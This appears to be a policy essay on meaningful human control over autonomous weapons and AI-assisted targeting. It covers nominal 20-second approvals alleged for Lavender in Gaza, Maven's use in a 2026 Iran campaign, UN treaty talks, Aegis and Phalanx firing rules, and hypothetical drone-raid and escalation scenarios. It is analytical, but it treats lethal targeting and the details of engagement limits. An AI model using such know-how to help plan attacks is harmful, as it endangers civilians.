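Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence systems have already made weak supervision seem normal. Militaries have automated these systems for decades, and operators have gradually gone from controlling the weapons to monitoring them. Bode and Watts found that operators often lack a good understanding of how the system works, a clear picture of the situation, or the time to question its output. This became the accepted standard through states' continued use of the systems, without a treaty.

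Their argument relies a good deal on accidents, so it cannot show how often operators supervise these systems well. The case for speed is also strongest in air defence. But the precedent could easily spread. If a few seconds of supervision counts as human control for a ship under missile attack, an officer planning an attack for tomorrow can claim that a few seconds is enough for that decision too.

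#### The moral crumple zone

When a nominally approved decision goes wrong, the person who approved it may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

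One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but the design of the cockpit and years of reliance on automation had helped put them in that position.

In the example of the strait, the log would record that a particular officer approved the attack on the fishing boat. It might not record that a commander had set a pace of one request every 30 seconds, or that a programmer had put the boat in a batch with nine real targets. But inquiries can look beyond the operators. The British inquiry into the Tornado, for example, did not simply blame the crew. The danger Elish describes is common, but how often it occurs depends on what investigators choose to examine.

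### The 20-second reviews in Gaza

The best-known claim about nominal approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in its war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen each person. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and spoke of spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024).

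In another passage, quoted by Common Dreams, a source called B. says that verification took "just a few seconds" and that officers had done more checks at first. If true, this is an example of the gradual slide described above. But the sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how widespread the practice was.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said its information systems were only tools and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In another statement, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database". UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

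The two sides agree that Lavender existed and that it helped to organise information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it recommended people to attack and whether analysts properly checked its output. In its reply, the military mostly describes what analysts were ordered to do and does not say how long their checks took, so the order could be genuine even if some officers ignored it.

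Kahn and colleagues believe the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they suggest that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept before a strike. That would mean commanders, rather than analysts, made the main decision. If a commander accepts weaker evidence, an analyst can follow the rules carefully and still approve many of the wrong people as targets.

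UPI cites a Guardian report that the database had identified 37,000 alleged targets. One person spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in about 206 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days and spending ten minutes on each would need about 11 weeks. An intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That may be true of a full investigation, but a ten-minute check seems feasible for a large military. If officers really spent 20 seconds on each target, that was probably because commanders wanted speed or did not value a longer check.

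More time would not necessarily have made the review effective either. A reviewer who confirms only that a target is male cannot distinguish a militant from any other man. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who sees only the same data could still reach the wrong answer, even with more time to study it.

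The 20-second figure remains an allegation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge such reports unless the military opens its systems to them, but suggests that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

### Software-aided targeting in the Iran war

The pace of the American campaign against Iran in 2026 is better documented. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, marks possible targets and suggests ways to attack them.

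Other figures describe the speed of the software or its users. The reporter Katrina Manson says language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day (GZERO Media, 2026). Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, the company behind Maven, compared two wars in an interview quoted by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

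| Figure | What it measures | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | One every 86 seconds |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | One every 4 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | Maven's reported capacity | One every 17 seconds |
| 2,000 in two weeks | One person's planning, according to Palantir | One every 5 minutes, in 12-hour days |

None of these figures measures how long an officer spent deciding whether to approve a strike. Many people can review targets at once, and they may have approved the first day's targets long before the war began. Palantir also has an interest in impressive numbers. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure.

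Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This sounds very much like nominal approval, but it is one person's experience, and accepting a possible target is not the same as ordering a strike. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

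Supporters of Maven argue that it can improve human judgment by saving time on other tasks. Drew Cukor, who led the project in its early years, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If software collected the data, analysts could have far more time to think about a target. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, and that people still review the labels it puts on images.

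This is a good argument for the software, but it depends on commanders using the saved time for checking. They can also use it to attack more targets. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what had been possible before Maven, which suggests that commanders used at least some of the saved time for more attacks.

The checks matter because the software makes mistakes. In US military tests up to 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, Tech Brew reports. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since then. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well it performed in Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Outside comparison is difficult even for earlier wars, because the number of past strikes in which Maven played a part remains classified. Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm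 in Somalia.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put it at more than 165. He writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. Some reports blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. The public therefore does not know whether Maven recommended the school as a target or how carefully anyone reviewed the target.

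Preliminary findings point to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, Money.bg's Bulgarian summary of American press reports. Satellite images show a wall had separated the school from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. A staff without AI could have made the same mistake from the same record. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed a recent picture of the building, a reason to doubt the record and enough time to compare the two.

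## What does meaningful human control require, and what do current rules demand?

Meaningful human control requires people to have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it, so nominal approval is not enough. Diplomats have argued about this idea for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop rules for autonomous weapons. None of the main standards limits how many machines one person may supervise or how many attacks that person may have to judge in an hour.

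### From a slogan to two conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it criticised British policy and called for such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who simply presses a button when a computer tells them to. In 2016 the group broke the idea down into predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

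The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried in 2018 to explain what makes this control. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For machines, this gave them two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
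- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its abilities and likely effects, and recognise their own responsibility for them.

Suppose one officer supervises sixty craft hunting enemy speedboats among fishing boats in a strait. We can test whether the system tracks a reason by changing one fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. If a fishing boat drifts close to the target and the craft holds fire, the system tracks that reason, even if the officer is looking elsewhere. If a crew raises a white flag and the software has no category for surrender, the system fails to track that reason, and would fail to do so for any crew in the strait. The officer can make up for this by watching the boats and cancelling attacks, but only for the boats the officer has time to watch.

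Tracing can fail even when the software works as its designers intended. The officer may know the strait well but be unaware that the software often mistakes low wooden boats for speedboats. An engineer may know about that mistake but not that anyone is using the software near a fishing fleet. Together they know enough, but tracing requires one person who understands both the system and its likely effects where it is operating. Writing the officer's name in the log doesn't meet that condition and may only put the officer in Elish's moral crumple zone.

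Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how reliably a system must respond or how much the responsible person must understand to meet these conditions. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant. A swarm that perfectly followed a ruthless commander's wishes would fail to respond to reasons that the law protects.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) adds that people must be able to contest what a system does. He also warns that organisations tend to turn such principles into logs, checklists and formal authorisations, which may demonstrate control only on paper.

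### Control over each attack or over the operation

Article 36 tied control to individual attacks, but many governments think a commander can exercise it by setting limits before an operation begins. Most of this debate has taken place in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked governments whether humans must exercise control when a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether control can be earlier and indirect.

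Human control over each attack is hard to define, partly because one attack can include many shots under the law of war. Lawyers might treat a six-hour sweep by sixty craft as a single attack or as forty. If it is a single attack, one judgment at the start might cover everything. Anyone who wants control over each attack therefore has to say where one attack ends and the next begins.

The expert group argued over this at its last session, which ended on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records much of the debate. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. He thought a duty to stay able to intervene throughout would contradict the notion of autonomy. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgment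 through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. He objected to wording that might require a human decision about each use.

Norway's delegate accepted that a judgment made before activating a weapon is sometimes enough, but not always. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean judging again when circumstances change. In Norway's view, people must then be able to apply the new judgment to the weapon.

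Pakistan's delegate found a similar problem in the chair's draft, which let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. A government could meet this requirement by making that determination in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Nigeria's delegate wanted to make clear that indirect control did not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement".

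These positions are closer than they first appear. Norway and Pakistan both accepted wording that said constant, direct control was not needed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also told the session that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, only over its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The disagreement is about whether someone must remain able to change what the weapon does when the facts change.

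That ability matters more in some operations than in others. When a ship's gun shoots down a missile over open sea, few relevant facts will change in the seconds available. During a six-hour operation in a busy strait, ferries will come and go, crews may surrender, and the enemy may agree to a ceasefire.

### The case for meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the idea of control. They argue that meaningful human control assumes fairly simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They expect the human role to shift from control to command as the number of robots per person grows and the robots become more capable.

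Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. The commander of the sixty craft might order them to keep missile boats away from a convoy until noon, stay north of a certain line, avoid attacks within half a mile of a ferry and risk no more than ten craft. One order could replace hundreds of approvals, which directly addresses coordination overload. It also makes fairly clear who is responsible. In the Australian doctrine they use, responsibility, authority and accountability all belong to the commander.

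Hepworth and colleagues overstate their criticism of meaningful human control, since neither the tracking and tracing conditions nor the ICRC's reading of the law requires micromanagement. Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand the problem, earn trust and treat initiative as a duty. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant may recognise a surrender that the orders never mentioned, and a court can punish the lieutenant for ignoring it, but software will detect one only if its developers have prepared it to.

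A more serious objection concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Suppose the commander agrees at dawn that the swarm may sink up to ten missile boats, and accepts some danger to fishing crews because the missile boats threaten the convoy. By ten o'clock the convoy has passed safely. The swarm then finds another missile boat beside two fishing boats. The danger to the fishing crews is the same as the commander accepted at dawn, but sinking the missile boat now achieves much less. The attack may now be disproportionate even though it stays within the commander's limits.

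Commanders already approve cruise missile strikes without watching the target until impact, which is a reasonable argument for this kind of command. But a cruise missile usually flies toward a target that someone has chosen, and the approval ends when it hits. Approval for a swarm may last for hours and cover boats that nobody had seen when the commander gave it. Command over the whole operation therefore works best where the commander can predict which targets and civilians the swarm will meet, or can stop it quickly when that prediction fails.

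### How the main standards compare

| Standard | What it requires or proposes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Internal Pentagon policy |
| ICRC position | People control the effects of each attack, and no autonomous weapon targets people | Partly the ICRC's reading of existing law, partly a proposal for a treaty |
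| UN expert group's elements, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law | Agreed by consensus but not binding |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, applies to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. US officials told the UN experts in 2018 that "appropriate" levels of human judgment was a flexible term, because no single level suits every situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues described the 2023 update as the source of the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon.

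The ICRC wants firmer limits. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also allow other autonomous weapons to target only things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A bus that soldiers borrow is a lawful target only while they are using it, and they may have stopped by the time the weapon strikes. In the strait, this rule would let autonomous weapons attack missile boats but not a fishing boat that the enemy had borrowed to lay mines.

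#### What the UN experts agreed

The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries involved at 128. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the elements a "monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. The elements include a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on risk and accountability.

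The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Governments disagreed over the change in word order. Israel's delegate thought people might read the old phrase as meaning continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan's delegate worried that if "human" described only "judgment", readers might think the machine could do the controlling. On the final day, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the new phrase created no legal standard beyond existing law, according to a second United Nations transcript.

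Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by removing references to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four are closely related to tracking and tracing, because a commander cannot foresee what an unpredictable weapon will do, and investigators may struggle to find out who was responsible for an untraceable decision. In den Bosch said the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, so some of this substance remains.

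The definition also covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. A program like Maven, which recommends targets to an officer, does not obviously qualify, even if the officer approves each one in a second. In den Bosch distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that officers have identified, from a category within which the weapon chooses its own targets. A batch of ten boats that software put together and an officer accepted arguably fits neither description. The rules could therefore miss some of the clearest cases of nominal approval.

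### What the review conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

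Early on 21 November the members agreed on a two-year mandate. The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Supporters of a treaty want clarity and a deadline. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate warned that countries would otherwise adopt a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. She said more discussion without a clear goal would not settle the remaining disputes. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners complained that some governments had used the consensus rule to prevent progress, and they wanted a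 one-year mandate to negotiate.

Russia's delegate replied in September that humanitarian law already fully applied to autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. He thought the weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each country to choose its own forms of human control. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that the United States also argued that existing law was enough. Türkiye's delegate did not want the group's work to become a step toward a binding treaty, and stressed that it must not hinder legitimate research or force countries to share source code. According to the Guardian, as cited in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia also dragged out the November talks.

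Existing law binds the people who use autonomous weapons, as the opponents say. But governments that accept this law still disagree about whether it requires a fresh human judgment during an operation, and a treaty would not necessarily settle that important question. If the members turned the September elements into a binding protocol word for word, countries could still disagree about what "control and human judgment" meant.

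In October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called that outcome a missed opportunity.

### No limit on the supervisor's workload

Directive 3000.09, the ICRC's proposals and the UN elements set no maximum workload, minimum decision time or limit on the number of systems per supervisor. At the September session, the ICRC's delegate pointed out that even the draft measures for limiting weapons lack specific thresholds, such as a maximum area of coverage or operating time.

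The draft that Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt at least mentioned limits on the number of engagements, but the chair's later proposal dropped the reference. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway's delegate said that limiting how many engagements a weapon may carry out before someone has to authorise more was a very practical safeguard.

Such a limit could still leave the supervisor overloaded. If each of the sixty craft may attack twice before it needs a new authorisation, the swarm can carry out 120 attacks. Spread evenly over six hours, that is one every three minutes. If the enemy sends all its boats at once, the same 120 attacks might come within ten minutes, or one every five seconds. The supervisor could not judge most of them, even though every craft stayed within its limit.

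No single limit on the number of machines per officer would suit both open water and a crowded port. But under rules that use words like "appropriate", each military decides both how much time its officers need and how fast it wants them to work.

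## How can the authority to fire be delegated in advance within limits?

A commander who will not have time to judge each attack can decide beforehand which attacks to allow. Bounded pre-delegation means giving engagement authority (the right to order or permit an attack on a particular target) to a system in advance, within set limits on target, place, time and number.

Warships have operated with authority to fire delegated in advance for decades, and human gunners follow similar rules. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, describes three standing orders. "Weapons hold" allows fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" allows fire only at targets the crew has positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows it at anything the crew has not positively identified as friendly. A gunner under "weapons free" doesn't ask permission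 for each shot, because the commander made the main decision when choosing the order.

### How a captain sets the rules for Aegis

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, lets a ship's crew write detailed rules for automatic fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes its four settings:

| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the object | Directs the attack and fires |
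| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the attack | Makes the final decision |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the attack | Takes a positive action before the missile launches |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that fits the rules | Can stop it, but need not approve |

The rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, match settings to threats. A ship might use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

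Officers and senior enlisted sailors start drafting the rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules to see whether any local traffic would trigger a launch, with a safety key turned off so that no current can reach the missiles. Only the captain, or a watch officer whom the captain has authorised in writing, can activate the rules for live use.

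Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer USS Ramage, gave Scharre a reason for automatic fire that is close to coordination overload. He thinks manual control works well against one or two missiles. But cruise missiles may arrive from several directions while a captain with only ten or twelve people on watch is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats. Crews therefore prepare a set of "saturation" rules that the captain can activate with one button.

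In a simulator, Galluch's team launched a missile manually in under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer turned the safety key on just before the shot and off right after it, and in another run the crew destroyed their own simulated missile in flight. This control is impressive, but the crew faced only one target at a time. If twenty missiles were arriving, the key would probably have to stay on.

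Scharre reports that Aegis ships had no similar accident in the nearly thirty years after the Vincennes. But Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no automatic rules active, so this record is better evidence of the crews' restraint than of how well the rules would work in a large attack.

### Phalanx and defences on land

Phalanx, the gun that defends ships at close range, uses much simpler rules. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, the gun's software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path will hit the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only if the speed falls within limits that people can adjust.

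In automatic control, Phalanx ranks the first six threats it detects at about 10,000 yards and opens fire at 4,000 yards, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 6,000 yards between in about 18 seconds, so the crew has very little time to notice a mistake.

Mistakes can also happen when the gun is under manual control. During a joint exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese ship Yugiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target. National Security Journal reports that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early. Both crew members ejected safely. An automatic block on firing while the aircraft was in the gun's engagement area could have prevented the accident.

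Several armies use similar defences on land. SIPRI reports that Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and may recommend not intercepting it if it threatens nothing important. Depending on the threat, operators of Iron Dome and Patriot either approve each launch or supervise automatic fire. Centurion C-RAM, a land-based version of Phalanx, can engage only incoming projectiles, while Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders.

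These systems put the important choices in different hands:

| System | Who writes the rules | Who turns on automatic fire | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The ship's crew, with the captain's approval | The captain, or an officer with written authority | Each launch, and a missile in flight |
| Phalanx | Its designers, with speed limits that people can adjust | A commander | The gun, within seconds |
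| Patriot in 2003 | Its designers, years beforehand | Operators, from a handful of modes | Each launch, if they act in time |

Scharre argues that automation on Aegis carries out the captain's intentions, while automation on Patriot carried out those of its designers, which the operators might not fully understand. Galluch had 18 years' experience when he took command of his ship, whereas the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

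### What each limit prevents

The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, which CCW GGE on LAWS published, mentions limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Commanders can add a required level of confidence, no-fire zones and conditions for handing the decision back to a person. Each guards against a different problem:

- A limit on target type prevents attacks on things the commander never considered. Phalanx, for example, ignores objects that are moving away.
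- A limit on area keeps the weapon to places where the commander has a good idea of who else is present.
- A limit on duration makes the permission expire before conditions have changed too much.
- A limit on shots stops a mistake from repeating until the weapon runs out of ammunition.
- A required level of confidence prevents fire at objects that the software rates as doubtful.
- No-fire zones protect known civilian routes even when the software gets an object's identity wrong. SIPRI says crews generally update air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft.
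- Handing-back conditions return the decision to a person when something unusual happens. Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets aimed at armoured vehicles, reportedly shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if it loses contact with the operator.

The Department of Defense designed its directive on autonomous weapons to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Confidence levels and no-fire zones mainly make a wrong shot less likely, while limits on duration and the number of shots mainly reduce the damage if the rules are wrong.

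Scharre's earlier report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), shows why duration and the number of shots matter. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a known or likely target. Harpy, an Israeli weapon, can search a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. Each could hit only one target, but a reusable drone with the same fault could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

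A minimum confidence level is a less dependable limit than it sounds. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition software labeled patterns as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though they looked like static to people. A commander's requirement of 99% confidence would not have screened out those errors.

### A ship facing a drone raid

Suppose a ship expects a raid by small drones that fly at 50 metres per second. At 2 p.m. the captain authorises automatic fire on small inbound objects within 10 km for 20 minutes, up to 12 shots. The order excludes an air corridor that civilian planes use. The software must be at least 90% confident that an object is a drone before it fires. If an object sends a civilian code, the software must refer it to an officer. Control also returns to the officer when the time or the shots run out.

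#### A normal raid

Eight drones cross the 10 km line together at 2.06, which leaves 200 seconds before they reach the ship. The system fires one shot at each, five seconds apart, and destroys six. It then fires again at the remaining two and destroys both. An officer who needed 20 seconds to approve each of those ten shots would have used all 200 seconds. At 2.20 the permission expires with two shots left, and the captain has to decide whether to renew it.

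#### A misclassified aircraft

A light aircraft flies toward the ship at 60 metres per second, and the software labels it a drone with 95% confidence. The system will not fire if the aircraft is inside the corridor. If it is outside but sending a civilian code, an officer has up to 167 seconds to decide what to do.

If the aircraft is outside the corridor and its transponder has failed, it meets every condition and the system fires. The limit of 12 shots doesn't help, because one may be enough to kill everyone on board. The officer might be able to destroy the interceptor in flight, but at 600 metres per second the interceptor would reach the aircraft in about 15 seconds.

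The captain could have protected this aircraft by excluding anything faster than 55 metres per second, but that would also have let a faster type of drone through. Limits help only if they are well chosen. Scharre believes that well-written Aegis rules would have prevented the Vincennes from shooting down the airliner, but Patriot's rules were too broad to prevent the shootdown of the Tornado.

#### An exhausted shot limit

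In a larger raid, 20 drones cross the line together. The system fires its 12 shots in about a minute and destroys nine. It then stops, with the other 11 about 7 km away. The officer has 140 seconds to authorise more shots, fire manually or try something else, such as jamming.

This pause is valuable if the system has been firing at decoys or at something that is not a drone, but dangerous if the raid is real and the officer hesitates. An enemy who knew the limit could send 12 cheap decoys first. A warning after the eighth shot would give the officer another 20 seconds to think.

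### Judging before the fight

The main argument for delegating the authority to fire in advance, within limits, is that it lets people exercise judgment when they have time for it. *Meaningful human command: Advance control directives* (2023) uses a medical precedent to argue that people can do the slow thinking needed for responsibility ahead of time, in an "advance control directive". To do this responsibly, decision-makers would have to work with a weapon through its development, simulations, exercises and trials, until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets.

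People can also test a rule before they use it, which they cannot do with a snap judgment. The crew in the example could replay a month of recorded air traffic and count how often the system would have fired. If it would have fired at two civilian helicopters, the captain could narrow the rule before anyone was in danger.

Militaries already accept a good deal of this kind of delegation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that many existing weapons, including anti-ship missiles that can pick specific targets from a group of ships, make the final choice of target within limits that designers or operators set beforehand. Deveraux (2026) proposes a framework for such weapons based on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. People would shape the limits of each mission, and operators would answer for the missions they authorised.

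Officers can set only the limits that designers have built into the software. A captain cannot exclude an air corridor if the software has no setting for that. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. The group therefore wants the government to certify systems before it awards contracts for them.

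### Why limits work less well on land

Rules for missiles at sea work poorly for people and vehicles on land. An object moving toward a warship at 300 metres per second is very probably a missile. A pickup truck driving toward a checkpoint may carry fighters, a family or both, and its speed and direction don't show which.

*Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by the American research organisation CNA, describes the risk of collateral damage as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that militaries first automated targeting mostly at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex than land. Landmines, which are used on land, are a discouraging exception.

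Even buyers of land weapons have been cautious. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, originally carried out every step of an attack on a person by itself. According to SIPRI, guns of this kind recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Prospective buyers asked for safeguards, and the manufacturer then added a setting in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. The manufacturer said in 2015 that all its customers used that setting.

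Some lawyers argue that a limit on area can make up for poor target recognition, so automatic fire might be lawful in a closed border zone where nobody could reasonably expect civilians. But that depends on the zone staying empty, and people fleeing a war may not know where the boundary is. The argument is much stronger for defences like C-RAM, because an incoming rocket looks much the same over land as over water.

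### Changing conditions and widening limits

A rule that made sense at 2 p.m. may be wrong at 2:12, when a rescue helicopter takes off from a nearby ship. The crew can add a no-fire zone around the helicopter, but only if they notice it in time and the software accepts changes during an attack. Permissions that expire sooner also help. If the captain had to renew the order every five minutes and each renewal took 20 seconds, three renewals would take one minute, much less than approving ten separate shots.

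A veto doesn't fully solve this problem when time is short. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls for guidelines on when a person should use a veto, and Scharre warns that operators may be unable to recall Harpys already in the air. A commander should therefore give weapons that may be impossible to recall narrower limits than a gun that an officer can switch off.

Commanders may also widen the limits under pressure. A captain who loses a ship to a drone that crossed the 10 km line too quickly will want 15 km next time, which more than doubles the area. Widening the limits may need no new technology. Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A new order could quickly remove that restriction.

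The revised US targeting doctrine foresees more autonomous weapons and calls for ethical guidance but does not provide it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. This gap gives some reason for concern, but a forecast about future weapons does not show that commanders have loosened the limits on existing ones.

A navy could make changes to the limits harder and more visible. On Aegis ships, written orders are already required when a captain delegates the power to activate automatic rules. A navy could also require someone outside the fight to approve any increase in the permitted area or number of shots, although this would take time and jamming might make it impossible.

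The discipline behind such rules may be hard to copy. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews, told Scharre that Navy leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. But the Army judged its commanders partly on how many trained crews they kept ready, which gave them a reason to keep Patriot training easy. Hawley doubted that the Army would insist on the rigour such systems need.

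### When two automated forces meet

Suppose the Northern and Southern navies are patrolling during a crisis. A Northern ship has permission to fire automatically at small inbound objects within 10 km. A Southern missile battery 60 km away has permission to fire automatically at any ship that destroys a Southern aircraft. A navigation fault sends a Southern surveillance drone toward the Northern ship, which shoots it down. The battery responds with two missiles, which arrive 200 seconds later, and the two countries are then fighting a battle without anyone having decided to start one.

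Both systems stayed within their limits. Because the battle began with the first shot, a cap on shots could not have prevented it. A person might have recognised the drone as lost or decided that it wasn't worth starting a war over.

Scharre worries about reusable autonomous drones, which were hypothetical when he wrote. A Harpy cannot return, so launching one amounts to a decision to use force. A navy could send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting had begun, and the drone's software might then decide to start it. This risk may lead governments to restrict their use of autonomous weapons. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, expects American leaders to limit these weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to missions such as gathering intelligence or deploying smart mines.

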